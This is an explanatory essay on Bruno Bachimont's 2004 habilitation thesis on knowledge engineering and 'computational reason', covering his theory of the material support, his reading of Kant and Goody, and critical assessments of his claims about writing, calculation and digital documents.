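# Bruno Bachimont's "Arts et sciences du numérique" and the critique of computational reason

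## What is Bachimont's habilitation, and what problem does it address?

Bruno Bachimont's *Arts et sciences du numérique* (2004) is a French habilitation thesis about computers and knowledge. Its subtitle translates as "knowledge engineering and critique of computational reason". Knowledge engineering is the discipline that designs tools for intellectual work, such as a program that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis or an index that helps an archivist find a passage in a recording. Bachimont, an engineer and philosopher, holds that people handle knowledge only indirectly, by interpreting texts, recordings and files. Knowledge engineers therefore have to work on these material objects and understand how people make sense of them.

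The thesis is a habilitation, which Université d'Orléans (2022) describes as the highest diploma in the French university system. A law of January 1984 created it to replace an older degree, the state doctorate. Holders may apply for professorships and supervise doctoral students. Candidates must show an original approach and command of a research strategy across a fairly wide field, which helps explain why the thesis ranges from Aristotle to file formats.

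Bachimont came to the subject as a builder of artificial intelligence systems. According to Ferri's *L'herméneutique matérielle* (2018), a retrospective review of the earlier work, he took a first doctorate in artificial intelligence in Paris in 1990 and then worked as an engineer in medical computing. That job led him to doubt the programme he had been trying to carry out. He took a second doctorate, in epistemology, at the École polytechnique in 1996. Its title describes a move from machines that think to machines that give people something to think about.

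In 1996 Bachimont criticized "formalism", a term under which Ferri distinguishes two ideas. The first comes from the Vienna Circle, the logical empiricists of the 1920s and 1930s, who held that the knowledge a statement conveys is the formal structure of its content. The second goes back to the mathematicians David Hilbert and Alan Turing, and holds that a formal system can be executed. Bachimont rejected the first as a way of modelling what people know but kept the second, so he did not object to computing itself.

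By 2004 he was working at the Université de technologie de Compiègne, an engineering university north of Paris, and at the Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA), which keeps the archives of French radio and television. He defended the habilitation at Compiègne on 12 January before seven jurors. Three were rapporteurs: the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, Catherine Garbay of the national research centre CNRS, and the computer scientist Jean-Marie Pinon. The examiners were the artificial intelligence researcher Alain Mille, the information scientist Jean-Michel Salaün, the linguist François Rastier, and the philosopher of technology Bernard Stiegler, who then directed the music research institute IRCAM. Stiegler and Rastier had already sat on the 1996 jury. As Bachimont admits in his acknowledgements, they are also two of the authors he relies on most, Stiegler for the account of technique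 and Rastier for the account of interpretation. Their approval is therefore weak evidence of how readers with different starting assumptions would judge the argument.

### From a science of intelligence to an engineering of inscriptions

What should a designer of tools for thinking know? An engineer normally answers by pointing to a science, such as mechanics for bridges. Bachimont reserves the word "technology" for making guided by scientific knowledge, and uses "technique" for making in general, including what people learn by trial and error.

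For a long time, artificial intelligence looked like the science that knowledge engineers needed. Its founders, who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, treated intelligence as a natural phenomenon. They hoped to find its laws and reproduce its behaviour, much as physicists do with heat or motion. Knowledge engineering was then the applied branch of this science. In a footnote, Bachimont explains the underlying theory of mind, which holds that knowing something means manipulating a formal, symbolic representation in the brain.

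The trouble showed in the design of knowledge-based systems, programs that solve problems from an explicit store of expertise. Designers usually collected what the experts knew, sketched a general model of how to solve the problem, filled it in with knowledge of the domain, and then turned the result into a program. Allen Newell, one of the Dartmouth researchers, had argued in 1982 for keeping the model separate from the code, since two quite different programs can embody the same knowledge. Designers disagreed, however, about where the model should come from. Some drew on a library of general reasoning methods and let each domain supply the vocabulary, assuming that the mind has its own operations, which are the same in every domain. Others began with the domain and expected it to have its own ways of reasoning.

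Bachimont sides with the second group. He holds that a lawyer and a doctor do not simply apply the same procedure to different vocabularies. He does not compare the two professions in detail, and his remark that interest in general methods had faded is evidence about fashion more than about how people think. He also concedes, awkwardly for his position, that once engineers model several domains, the models tend to converge, because modelling brings out what the domains share and plays down the rest. He therefore describes the universal method as becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy.

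From this he concludes more generally that knowledge is a form of social and cultural behaviour, which many disciplines can study but none has exclusive authority over. There is thus no science of knowledge from which a technology could follow. Only critique remains, in the philosophical sense of examining what each theory can contribute and the limits of its authority. He recognises the objection that a discipline that only criticises could never build anything.

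Bachimont resolves this problem by reading the name "knowledge engineering" as a metonymy, a figure of speech in which one word stands for another closely tied to it. In his view, engineers actually build and transform inscriptions. An inscription is a physical object whose use depends on an interpretation, which follows the norms of its context. A reader attends to what the object signifies and passes over what it is made of. For example, storing a text in ASCII, the standard code for letters, lets a program search the text, compare it or change it character by character. These possibilities affect how people read the text but do not determine what it means.

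Bachimont recognises that the metonymy needs more justification than this. It is common sense that people can process knowledge once somebody has written it down, but that would justify only an engineering of documents. To speak of engineering *knowledge*, he needs the converse claim, that knowledge can become an object for anyone only through some inscription. His theory of the support, which ties what people can understand to the material that carries it, has to establish this claim.

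Bachimont breaks most sharply with the original project of artificial intelligence in the conclusion of the habilitation. He observes that most tasks people give to knowledge-based systems concern a representation of the world, not the world itself. The engineer therefore need not imitate the user's reasoning in order to replace it. The better aim is to arrange representations so that users can do the reasoning themselves. Bachimont leaves open, for the new discipline, what knowledge ultimately is, but he writes that only human beings can take on interpretation in its full complexity. He bases this on the claim that any program processes signs by their form and outside their context, so he means it to hold for better programs too.

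### A science and an art

The discipline has two parts because inscriptions are both material objects and carriers of meaning. Computer science, logic, signal processing and similar fields study them as material objects. Results in these fields are repeatable, since the same operation on the same file gives the same output. The meaning of inscriptions is studied by what Bachimont, following Rastier and the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, calls the sciences of culture. A linguist or a historian can describe how readings vary with context and which norms they follow or bend. This description can guide how a machine is used, but a machine cannot be derived from it.

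A database controls meaning tightly because every item has a type that determines which operations make sense for it. The meaning of a box of collected letters, by contrast, shifts with the reader and the purpose. Yet Bachimont holds that both are inscriptions that need interpreting. He denies that the formal notation "contains" its meaning while the letters only express theirs. The formal notation just lets people recover an agreed interpretation more reliably.

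The "arts and sciences" of the title are therefore a science of formal transformations and an art of interpreting their results. Bachimont's use of "art" is slightly inconsistent. In one place it means the interpretive half, and in another it means the whole discipline, in the old sense of the Greek *technē*, a skilled practice that draws on sciences without being one.

Bachimont thinks digital technology marks out a field, whereas "knowledge engineering" is too broad to do so. By 2004 managers spoke of financial engineering and human-resources engineering, and he suspects that the word "engineering" mostly served to suggest efficiency. "Knowledge" covers nearly everything people do. Digital technology defines a field because a single technical system now carries text, sound, image and the tools for handling them. That same universality also multiplies inscriptions until readers can no longer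 orient themselves, which is why he thinks the new "computational reason" calls for a critique.

### Technique as a device

Before turning to knowledge, Bachimont asks what engineers make in general. He answers that they make devices (*dispositifs*), material arrangements in space that produce and determine a course of events in time. In a combustion engine, the placing of cylinders, pistons and valves fixes a cycle of four phases, which he lists as intake, compression, explosion and expansion (the standard list ends with exhaust). Similarly, the arrangement of a clock's spring and wheels determines how the hands move, given the forces at play.

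This account treats technique as a way of dealing with the future. People know that something will happen next but not what, and a device lets them make one outcome as certain as the present. That certainty is conditional, as Bachimont shows with an example from Aristotle. A stone thrown into the air must fall, though not necessarily on someone's foot. If it is thrown up directly above the foot, however, it will land there and hurt. Building a device means bringing together the conditions under which the desired result has to happen. Control is never complete, so engineers keep revising their devices.

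He continues that a mechanism, without its physical matter, is a calculation. Space is then like a program, and running it yields time. Bachimont states this more than he argues for it, but it matters a good deal because it lets him present the computer as the device that reveals mechanisms to have been calculations all along.

Bachimont also distinguishes a device, which must work without anyone's judgement, from a method, which is a set of rules that people have to interpret, as when a carpenter decides what will count as a nail for a particular hammer. Engineers need both, because a device that runs by itself still has to fit into somebody's work.

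### Techno-science and techno-culture

Every device therefore has an internal coherence, which experts can certify using physics or logic, and an external coherence, which is its fit with the setting where people use it. Bachimont argues that no expert can certify external coherence and that people can only debate it, with better or worse arguments. He criticizes engineers, himself included, for habitually building machines before asking what they might be for.

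"Techno-science" is Bachimont's name for the present regime, in which technical problems steer research and scientists increasingly study a world that technique has made. It typically proceeds by naturalisation, which means treating life, thought or society as a natural phenomenon in order to reproduce and control it. He accepts that naturalisation is part of any device but disputes that it suffices. Building a satellite launcher already requires combining several branches of physics with the chemistry of fuels. When the human setting must also be taken into account, the available models have the form of natural science but lack its predictive power. He cites public disputes over genetically modified organisms and radioactive waste to show how more science can bring more uncertainty.

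Bachimont's alternative is "techno-culture", which he presents as still to be built. Engineers would draw on the sciences of culture while designing a system, not just when selling it. His model is a scene from Plato's *Gorgias*, in which the orator Gorgias boasts of persuading patients to take medicine that his brother, a doctor, could not get them to take. Plato tells the story to criticize rhetoric. Bachimont grants that a city would be foolish to appoint the orator as its physician, but argues that the physician still has to persuade. So the engineer, whose own motto is "it works!", must combine the researcher, whose motto is "it's proved!", with the rhetorician, whose motto is "agreed!". For Bachimont, the modern sophist is the expert who goes straight from knowing how a thing was built to pronouncing on what it will mean for society.

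Much of this seems right and fairly modest, since proving that a machine works does not settle whether anyone should use it. Bachimont's stronger claim is that in some domains demonstration will never apply, whatever progress science makes, because formalising human affairs alters them. Idealisation alone cannot be the obstacle, because physicists also idealise, for example by assuming frictionless planes, and still predict well. Bachimont has to show that context is part of what makes something a cultural fact, in a way that friction is not part of what makes something a falling body. He asserts this, quoting Heidegger and Rastier, but does not prove that a mathematical social science is impossible.

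### The plan and the later books

The habilitation has two parts, one on foundations and one on applications, with two main chapters in each. Bachimont assigns every chapter a domain and a contribution:

| Chapter | Theme | Domain | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Technique and engineering | Epistemology | Techno-culture |
| 3 | Material inscription and knowledge | Epistemology of the digital | Computational reason |
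| 4 | Formal inscription of knowledge | Knowledge representation | Ontologies (formal lists of a domain's concepts and relations) |
| 5 | Documentary inscription of knowledge | Document engineering | Multimedia indexing |

According to Ferri, two books grew out of the habilitation, *Ingénierie des connaissances et des contenus* ("Engineering of knowledge and content") in 2007 and *Le sens de la technique* ("The meaning of technique") in 2011. The first is subtitled "the digital between ontologies and documents", and ontologies and documents are the subjects of chapters 4 and 5. The second is subtitled "the digital and calculation".

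## How can a tool or a page make a new thought possible?

Bachimont bases his case for an engineering of knowledge on the theory of the support, whose central thesis is that the physical properties of an inscription condition how intelligible it is. Some of these properties belong to the substrate, such as paper and ink in a scroll or a bound book. Others belong to the format, meaning the shapes people put on the substrate, such as pictographs or the letters of an alphabet. "Condition" is weaker than "determine". For example, a bound book makes it easy to compare two distant passages but does not determine what a reader will conclude from them.

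Ferri traces the theory to the 1996 thesis, where Bachimont argued that knowledge is always the interpretation of a material inscription. In 2004 Bachimont still presented it as a set of hypotheses for later work in philosophy, media studies and computing to confirm, refute or revise.

### Knowing as being able to act

Bachimont adds six theses to the central one:

1. Knowledge is the capacity to perform an action in order to reach a goal.
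2. A technical object prescribes actions through its material structure, which makes it the material inscription of a piece of knowledge.
3. All knowledge has a technical origin, because people gain the capacity to act only by repeating actions that technical objects prescribe.
4. Knowledge prescribes either a change in the world of things, in which case the object is an instrument, or a reformulation in the world of representations, in which case it is a "semiotic" inscription, one that carries signs.
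5. A thought is a reformulation that consciousness carries out on the person's own body.
6. Consciousness is pure directedness towards things. Its rewritings are interpretations and not the output of a mechanism.

Bachimont deliberately defines knowledge broadly enough to cover both hammering in a nail and proving a theorem. Someone who succeeds once by luck does not yet know how to do the task, because having a capacity means being able to exercise it again. Bachimont admits that any starting definition begs the question to some extent, and hopes to correct this one as the argument proceeds.

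Bachimont also uses "prescribes" in a milder sense than the word suggests. His example is a pair of electric shears that works only when the user has both hands on the grip. The designer has built a safety rule into the handle, so the user can forget the rule and concentrate on the shape they are cutting. In this sense, every technical object is also a memory aid.

Bachimont's argument relies mostly on the third thesis, that all knowledge depends on technique, which he thinks he can prove from his definitions. For him, to know is to be able to repeat an action. Repeating it requires some memory of what to repeat, and memory requires a structure that lasts in space while time passes. A material structure that prescribes a repetition is technical by definition.

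The obvious counterexample is a skill like swimming, which people carry in their muscles and nerves. Bachimont replies that the body is itself a technical object. This keeps the proof valid, but only by widening "technical" to cover anything capable of memory. A sceptic can accept the conclusion and still doubt that pages and recordings contribute anything that bodies could not, so showing that they do requires a separate argument.

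A reader who understands a sentence puts it into other words, and Bachimont also holds that this paraphrase is a new inscription whose support is the reader's body. He describes thinking as writing on oneself. Bodily inscriptions are private, and they keep changing because the body is alive. He distinguishes this view from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "language of thought", in which thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner code. For Bachimont, consciousness has no interior that could contain such sentences. He does not say what a bodily inscription is physiologically, so "writing" remains close to a metaphor here.

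### Kant and the melody

Bachimont turns to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, first published in 1781, for the missing argument. Kant asks how scattered impressions can become the experience of one object. Suppose somebody hears the first line of "Happy Birthday". Its six notes arrive one after another, and each has gone by the time the next one sounds, so the melody is never present at any single instant.

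Kant answers that the mind performs three syntheses, or acts of putting together. In the synthesis of apprehension, the listener runs through the notes in order and takes them as a group. This is possible only with the synthesis of reproduction, in which imagination keeps the earlier notes present while the later ones arrive. Hearing a melody also requires the synthesis of recognition, in which a concept serves as the rule for which sounds belong together and how. The listener therefore hears one melody and leaves out a cough from the next room.

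The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self* quotes Kant's example of counting, in which people who forget that they have been adding one unit to another will never know that they are producing a total. The same entry notes that neither apprehension nor reproduction can occur without the other, and that only recognition seems to require concepts.

Kant adds that all these impressions must belong to a single consciousness before any concept can unify them. Bachimont thinks this assumes part of what Kant set out to explain, which is how separate things come to be present together. He objects more to Kant's claim that the basic concepts, the categories, are the same for everyone in every period, because he finds it hard to accept that history and culture do not affect the structure of thought. But he does not want to return to empiricism, which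 derives knowledge from experience alone, because he agrees with Kant that it cannot explain why scientific knowledge is universal and necessary.

He therefore looks for a "local necessity", a constraint that binds people but varies with their material and cultural surroundings. Tools seem to him to fit this description, because people make them at a particular time and place, and anyone who uses one has to follow its way of working. Written arithmetic could be an example, since anyone who adds numbers in decimal columns has to carry when a column passes nine, a rule unknown to someone counting on fingers.

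In the same example, local necessity explains the procedure better than it explains why both people find that seven and five make twelve. Bachimont faulted empiricism for failing to account for universal knowledge, but a necessity that holds only for the users of a given tool does not account for it either.

### Handing the syntheses to the tool

Bachimont then assigns each synthesis to the tool. Spoken words follow one another and vanish, but a written page performs the synthesis of apprehension by presenting them side by side, so the reader doesn't have to hold them together. A sound recording performs the synthesis of reproduction, because it repeats a speech or a melody that people would otherwise have to recall in imagination. Finally, every tool keeps some things and drops others, and this selection plays the role of the concept. Alphabetic writing, for example, keeps the distinct sounds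 of a language but drops most of the intonation, and a sound engineer has to choose what to capture.

The match is closest for the page and looser for the recording. In *L'imagination transcendantale en mille points*, Bernard Stiegler (2020) follows Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, in separating two kinds of memory. "Primary retention" is a listener's hold on the note just past while the melody continues. "Secondary retention" is the recollection of a melody heard yesterday. Stiegler argues that Kant confused the two in describing reproduction. This confusion carries over into Bachimont's transfer. A recording can replace yesterday's recollection, but the listener still has to keep the first note in mind while the second one sounds.

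Selection raises a different difficulty. A microphone that misses low sounds leaves something out, but it does not recognize the remaining sounds as parts of one thing, which is what Kant's concept is for. Bachimont partly allows for this when he writes that a tool makes a proposal to consciousness but does not replace it, since two people can hear the same disc differently.

Bachimont replaces Kant's vocabulary with three terms of his own. The "time of apprehension" is the time in which someone lives through an experience. The "space of presentation" is where the elements of that experience appear together, and the "structure of presentation" is the arrangement that determines which elements go together and how. A book's pages provide the space and its layout provides the structure, but readers set their own pace. A recording sets the pace for listeners but provides no such space, so their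 bodies have to serve as one. Bachimont uses this contrast to distinguish writing from calculation, which he sees as the purest way to prescribe how something unfolds in time.

The body's role also explains why Bachimont rejects the argument of the Frankfurt School social theorists Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer that sound film leaves its viewers no room for imagination. He replies that a film fixes the flow of images but not what each viewer retains, because past experience has shaped every body differently. Similarly, people who have heard a symphony many times notice things in it that a newcomer misses. He compares tools to a blind person's cane, which becomes part of the living body instead of deadening it.

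### The debt to Stiegler

Much of this comes from Stiegler, whom Bachimont credits with many of the intellectual upheavals behind the thesis. Bachimont borrows the formula that technique is both "constituted and constituting" from Stiegler's 1994 book. People make tools, which then shape what people can experience and think.

Stiegler's lecture closely parallels Bachimont's argument. He gave it at a Paris lycée in 2002, according to its English version, *Transcendental imagination in a thousand points* (2018). Stiegler adds a third kind of retention to Husserl's two, "tertiary retention", which is memory held in an object. Before the phonograph, he observes, nobody could hear the same performance of a melody twice. Once people could, they found that the second hearing differed from the first although the sound had not changed, which shows that earlier memories select what a listener retains.

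Stiegler also takes up Kant's remark that thinking of the number one thousand differs from picturing a thousand things. He prints rows of dots to show that nobody can see at a glance how many there are, then argues against Kant that nobody could have conceived of a thousand at all without fingers, pebbles, an abacus or written numerals. Kant's critique itself depended on paper, since he could reread and rearrange his thoughts only after writing them down.

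Stiegler links each of the three syntheses to a different kind of retention and assigns only recognition to external memory, whereas Bachimont assigns all three to the tool. It is unclear how much Bachimont took from Stiegler's reading of Kant. Stiegler develops that reading in *Technics and Time, 3* (2010; French original 2001). Bachimont lists this volume in his bibliography, but he cites only the 1994 volume in his pages on synthesis.

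### From *rosa* to the declension

Bachimont uses writing as his test case. In spoken Latin, *rosa* and *rosae*, two forms of the word for "rose", may occur minutes apart. On a page, a grammarian can pick them out, put them side by side and notice that the stem stays the same while the ending changes with the word's role in the sentence. Repeating this with other nouns leads to the concept of a declension, a regular pattern of endings.

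The scribe who wrote the words down needed some notion of a speech sound, but not of a declension. Somebody could then form the concept of a declension from the words brought together on the page, although that concept had not guided the scribe. Bachimont says this inverts Kant's order, in which the concept comes first and makes the synthesis possible.

The declension example is a good one, but it weakens Kant's position less than Bachimont suggests. As Bachimont notes, the grammarian already uses the concept of "the same word form" to collect the words. A declension is also an ordinary concept drawn from experience, and Kant did not think that people are born with those. He held that categories such as number and cause are fixed, and a grammarian who counts two forms of one word is using number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kantian Conceptualism/Nonconceptualism* (2020) explains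 that scholars also dispute how far Kant thought the intellect shapes what the senses take in, so the order that Bachimont inverts is one of several readings of Kant. The example supports the claim that particular concepts have a technical history, but it does not show that the categories have one.

Latin speakers did not need writing to get their endings right. Bachimont can accept this, because he distinguishes tacit knowledge, which people use without stating it, from explicit knowledge, which they have put into some code. His claim must therefore be that writing helped people make the pattern of endings explicit.

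### Lists, tables and formulas

The anthropologist Jack Goody had already studied such effects on a larger scale. His book *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977) appeared in French as *La raison graphique*, or "graphic reason". According to the article *Sur La Raison graphique*, Goody treated writing more as a specific way of producing thought than as a code for transcribing speech. Bachimont takes from Goody three structures that writing makes available.

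A list takes items out of the flow of speech and places them one below another. The writer has to decide what belongs on it, and so begins to classify. Bachimont suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the ancient idea of the cosmos as an ordered whole may be a by-product of alphabetic writing.

A table gives an item meaning through its position in a row and a column, and an empty cell can suggest what ought to fill it. Bachimont cites Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table of the chemical elements, but he wrongly writes that it predicted the discovery of uranium, which chemists had known since 1789, eighty years before Mendeleev published the table. Mendeleev did predict an unknown relative of silicon with an atomic weight of about 72, which he called eka-silicon. In 1886 the German chemist Clemens Winkler discovered germanium, whose atomic weight is 72.6. The corrected example supports Bachimont's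 point, since people can see a gap in a layout, but the gap was meaningful only because the properties of elements recur.

A formula lets people reason from the shape of signs without thinking about what the signs mean. A pupil can turn *x* + 3 = 7 into *x* = 4 without asking what *x* stands for. Bachimont sees this trust in form as the origin of computing.

### Does the support dictate the thought?

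This can sound like technical determinism, the view that inventions drive changes in society and thought. Bachimont cites Lynn White, who argued that the stirrup transformed warfare and with it the social order. He also cites opponents of such claims. The historian Marc Bloch suggested in a study of water mills that new ways of harnessing animals were more a consequence of social change than a cause. Some sociologists go further and treat technique itself as a social construction, while others hold that new media leave the basic conditions of communication unchanged.

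Bachimont takes a middle position. He holds that an innovation changes what people can think and exchange, and the standards by which they judge the result, but doesn't make any particular cultural change inevitable. This answers the charge of determinism but makes the theory less precise. If a support only makes a thought possible, the theory is consistent with the facts whether or not anyone has that thought. To test it, one would have to look for people who form the same concept just as easily without the support.

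Bachimont himself raises another objection, that tools may only store knowledge somebody already had, as a measuring instrument embodies the theory behind it. Minds would then come first after all. He answers that a mind never meets its tools without a body, which also remembers and selects, so no pure reason stands behind the tools. But this only moves the question to the body, whose basic capacities no engineer designed. Later in the chapter he says that human beings and their techniques evolved together and that neither came first. The Latin example is a better reply than either of these, because readers could find the concept of a declension in the written forms *rosa* and *rosae*, although the people who wrote them down had not put it into their script.

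Goody's thesis is most open to criticism as a historical claim. Writing usually reaches a society along with schools, tax offices and priesthoods, any of which might teach people to classify. Bachimont mentions that Elizabeth Eisenstein, the historian of printing, accepted a major link between media and culture but showed how many other factors were at work. He does not apply her caution to Goody. People who cannot write also sort plants, animals and relatives into kinds, so classification as such cannot come from the list.

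The thesis is easier to defend when it is limited to particular techniques. A table with rows and columns needs a surface, and long calculations are hard to do without marks. Showing that writing also produces a whole "classifying reason" that governs how literate people see the world requires evidence that separates the effects of writing from those of schooling and administration. Bachimont gives no such evidence in his discussion of Goody, and he refers readers to his 1996 thesis for the historical and anthropological arguments.

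## What is computational reason, and is it a new way of thinking?

If writing gave people the list, the table and the formula, computers may give them other structures to think with. Bachimont calls the form of thought that would result "computational reason". The phrase is older than the habilitation. Collomb (2017), in *Faire compter les machines*, credits it to a chapter Bachimont published in 2000, which presents artificial intelligence as "dynamic writing". The file name of the chapter's online copy includes "Cerisy", a conference centre in Normandy, and the year 1996, so he probably gave a first version there as a talk.

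Ferri (2020), in *De la raison graphique à la raison computationnelle*, points to Bachimont's 1996 doctoral thesis for the underlying idea. On this account, a formal system running on a computer is a support for knowledge, like a book, rather than a model of some field. People who interpret its results can arrive at knowledge that nobody had put into it.

### Signs made for manipulation

Bachimont derives computational reason from a crisis in mathematics. At the end of the nineteenth century, paradoxes appeared in set theory, the theory of finite and infinite collections. Hilbert's remedy began with the physical act of writing a finite number of symbols in a finite time. If mathematicians treated a proof as a string of meaningless marks that fixed rules transform, they could check it as mechanically as a sum. They could then try to show that the rules never lead to a contradiction such as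 0 = 1.

Bachimont restates this, in terms he admits are anachronistic, as the question of whether one program can verify that the program for writing mathematics never produces a contradiction. Logicians in the first half of the twentieth century showed that it cannot. Bachimont is interested in the by-product of this failure, an exact account of how to transform writing without understanding it.

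In 1936 Turing turned this account into an imaginary machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The tape, head and states stand for the mathematician's paper, pen and states of mind. At each step, the symbol under the head and the current state determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, regardless of what the symbols mean.

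Bachimont concludes that a sign in a computer exists to be manipulated, whereas a word exists to mean something. He adds that discreteness and calculation imply each other, because calculation needs separate units and separate units have value only through the ways a calculation can combine them. Neither implication is obvious. The letters of the alphabet are separate units, but people mostly read them without calculating anything. A slide rule multiplies by lining up lengths, which vary continuously. Bachimont can reply that he means calculation in Hilbert's formal sense, but calculation in that sense needs separate units by definition.

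### "It has been manipulated"

According to Bachimont, anyone looking at a digital document takes for granted that "ça a été manipulé", "it has been manipulated". He calls this assumption the document's "noema", a term from phenomenology that he takes over from the critic Roland Barthes. Barthes wrote in 1980 that anyone looking at a photograph supposes "ça a été", "that has been", because light from the thing itself once struck the film.

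Bachimont reasons that digitising something cuts it into units that a machine can rearrange, and that the final arrangement does not reveal which operations produced it. A file containing the number 12 does not show whether somebody added 7 and 5 or multiplied 3 by 4. In this sense, he writes, a digital document has no memory. He therefore puts digital images closer to painting than to photography, even when they come from a camera.

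He also calls calculation "autothetic", meaning that it posits only itself. The term contrasts with Stiegler's "orthothetic", which describes a record that exactly posits something outside itself. A calculated result guarantees that a calculation took place, but not that it matches anything in the world.

Within two pages, Bachimont moves from saying that digital content is "possibly" falsified to saying it is "always" falsified. Only the weaker claim follows from his argument, because a perfect copy of a file is also the product of a calculation, and nobody has falsified it.

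Digital signatures are a harder test. The signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the result, and the check fails if even a single bit of the file has changed. Unless the cryptography is broken, a signed file is harder to alter unnoticed than a sheet of paper. But the signature is additional data, and somebody outside the file has to vouch that the key belongs to the supposed signer. The signature also doesn't certify anything that happened before the signing, so a forger can sign a doctored photograph and the check will still succeed.

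So the claim about memory is roughly true of a string of bits taken alone, though slightly too strong even there, because editing a picture often leaves statistical irregularities that specialists can detect. It is false of digital documents as people commonly use them, with logs, version histories and signatures. But someone has to set up that kind of memory, whereas a photographic negative gets some of it from the way light acts on film.

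### Unfolding space into time

Bachimont argues that computing reverses what writing does. Writing gathers into one space what speech scatters over time, whereas a program, like any device, is an arrangement in space that unfolds as a series of steps in time. He writes that a program "certifies" the future, since the result must follow once the starting conditions hold. He also sees a loss in this, because nothing unexpected can happen in a future that people can calculate from the present.

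Unlike a page, which gives an overview, calculation allows what Bachimont calls "systematic exploration", which means testing every member of a set of possibilities.

Suppose a host is choosing among three guests. Anna or Ben must come, Anna will come only if Clara does, and Ben and Clara refuse to meet. In logical notation, these conditions form a formula with three variables: (A or B) and (not A or C) and not (B and C). Each variable is true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible guest lists. A short program can test them in order and find the two that work, Ben alone and Anna with Clara.

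The program is a few lines of text. The space is the set of eight lists, which nobody has to write down, and the time is the eight steps needed to go through them. With 30 guests, the text hardly grows, but the number of lists rises to 1,073,741,824. At a million lists a second, the search would take about 18 minutes. Written out by hand, fifty to a page, the lists would fill more than 21 million pages. Testing every list is the simplest method, but other programs are faster because they rule out many lists at once.

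Bachimont then pairs each of Goody's three structures with one that he attributes to calculation:

| Graphic reason | Computational reason | What the newer structure adds |
|---|---|---|
| List | Program | A route through the possibilities |
| Table | Network | Communication between the cells |
| Formula | Layer | Freedom to ignore the calculations underneath |

A list only groups items, whereas a program specifies how to go through them. Bachimont describes a network as a dynamic table because its cells, unlike those of an ordinary table, act on one another. A spreadsheet is a rough example, since changing one figure updates every total that depends on it.

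The third pair, the formula and the layer, concerns what people can ignore. A formula lets them ignore what its signs mean, and a layer lets a programmer write "and" and "or" without asking how the machine carries them out. In the guest-list program, a compiler translates these words into processor instructions, which circuits execute as changes of voltage, but the host can trust the answer without knowing any of this.

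Bachimont concludes from these pairs that graphic reason led people to see the world as classes and hierarchies, and that computational reason leads them to see it as networks and as the running of programs. He illustrates the first with the classification of species and the second with the genetic code. The second example is unfortunate, because biologists usually set out the genetic code as a table that matches 64 triplets of chemical letters to amino acids or to a signal to stop. He may be thinking of the genome as the cell's program, an idea that Ferri counts among those that spread with information theory.

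### How well does the analogy hold?

Goody argued from fieldwork in northern Ghana and from the word lists of ancient Mesopotamia. Bachimont proposes his three structures by analogy with Goody's but offers no comparable evidence, not even a single worked case like the Latin declension. To make the case for computing, he would have to show that people formed a concept from a program's output and failed to form it without the program. Such cases may well exist, but the habilitation does not describe any.

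The network is the weakest of the three. Bachimont writes that for graphic reason a network is a labyrinth, a figure of the irrational, and that calculation made it intelligible. Yet Leonhard Euler solved a network problem in the 1730s, when he proved that nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. He counted the bridges that reached each piece of land so that he would not have to go through all the possible routes. In the 1930s the psychiatrist Jacob Moreno drew networks of who liked whom in small groups. Bigot (2018), in *Instruments, pratiques et enjeux d’une recherche numériquement équipée*, reproduces drawings by both men in a chapter on Gephi, a program for visualising networks. Computers made it possible to deal with networks too large to take in at a glance, which is a real gain but a smaller one than making networks intelligible.

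Turing's work also limits the claim that a program certifies the future. It implies that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end. For example, a program could examine the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Each step follows strictly from the one before, but knowing in advance whether the program will stop would settle a well-known conjecture. In a study of Turing, Longo and Lassegue treat this relationship between determinism and unpredictability as central. Bachimont reports a closely related result eight pages earlier, when he explains why Hilbert's plan failed, but he does not apply it to his own claim.

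The claim does hold for a search through a finite set, which has to end. Collomb, citing Bachimont's 2010 book, describes computation as the exploration of a vast but finite set of possibilities, a wording that avoids the problem. Even so, the host with 30 guests knows only that an answer will come and has to run the program to learn what it is. Bachimont concedes that when several programs interact, the result may be neither predictable nor coherent. This is hard to reconcile with his description of computational reason as bringing "the time of prediction".

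### A faster kind of writing?

Systematic exploration is not new in principle. Eight guest lists fit on a scrap of paper, and logicians were testing formulas with tables of this kind before electronic computers existed. Ferri goes further and holds that computational reason is essentially graphic reason, set in motion by a support that can calculate. Ferri sees Turing's machine as the end product of a long reflection on what people do with pencil and paper.

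Collomb also places calculation within the culture of writing, as the formula taken to an extreme, but adds that at this extreme it becomes something different in kind. This seems to describe the 30-guest case better. Nobody can survey 21 million pages, so the paper version would not give a reader the overview that makes writing useful. But Collomb's claim that there is no calculation without writing is too strong unless it means only formal calculation, because people calculated with pebbles and counters without writing anything down.

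Ferri suggests adding the diagram to Goody's three structures. The oldest systematic example is the square of opposition, a figure that shows how statements such as "all swans are white" and "some swans are not white" exclude or imply one another. Adding the diagram spoils the symmetry of Bachimont's table, where it has no counterpart, but also helps explain how Euler and Moreno could work with networks on paper. Otherwise Ferri follows Bachimont closely, and even repeats the mistake about Mendeleev and uranium.

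A more serious problem for Bachimont comes from Collomb's criticism of a different theory, Yves Jeanneret and Emmanuël Souchier's account of the software texts behind what appears on a screen. Drawing on the media theorist Wendy Chun, Collomb argues that a program's text never translates perfectly into its execution. Some compiled code never runs, for example, and faults can produce displays that no programmer wrote. But Bachimont says that execution only unfolds in time what the program already is in space. That is true of Turing's imaginary machine, but what happens on a real machine also depends on the hardware, the other programs running and the data that arrive.

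These readers have used the idea more than they have tested it. All three have ties to Bachimont's university at Compiègne. Ferri was working there in 2020, and Collomb and Bigot earned their doctorates there, with Bachimont on Bigot's jury.

### Two questions in place of one

By the mid-2010s researchers were applying statistics to huge collections of records about human activity, and Bachimont revised his idea to account for this work. Bachimont (2015), in *Le numérique comme milieu*, separates two questions that the habilitation had treated as one. "Computational reason" now refers to how science changes when calculation governs its principles, and "the digital" to how experience changes when people deal with the world through tools whose calculations they don't see. He observes that people had calculated for centuries without anyone speaking of a rupture. The digital begins when objects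 made for other purposes, such as showing a film, also work by calculation.

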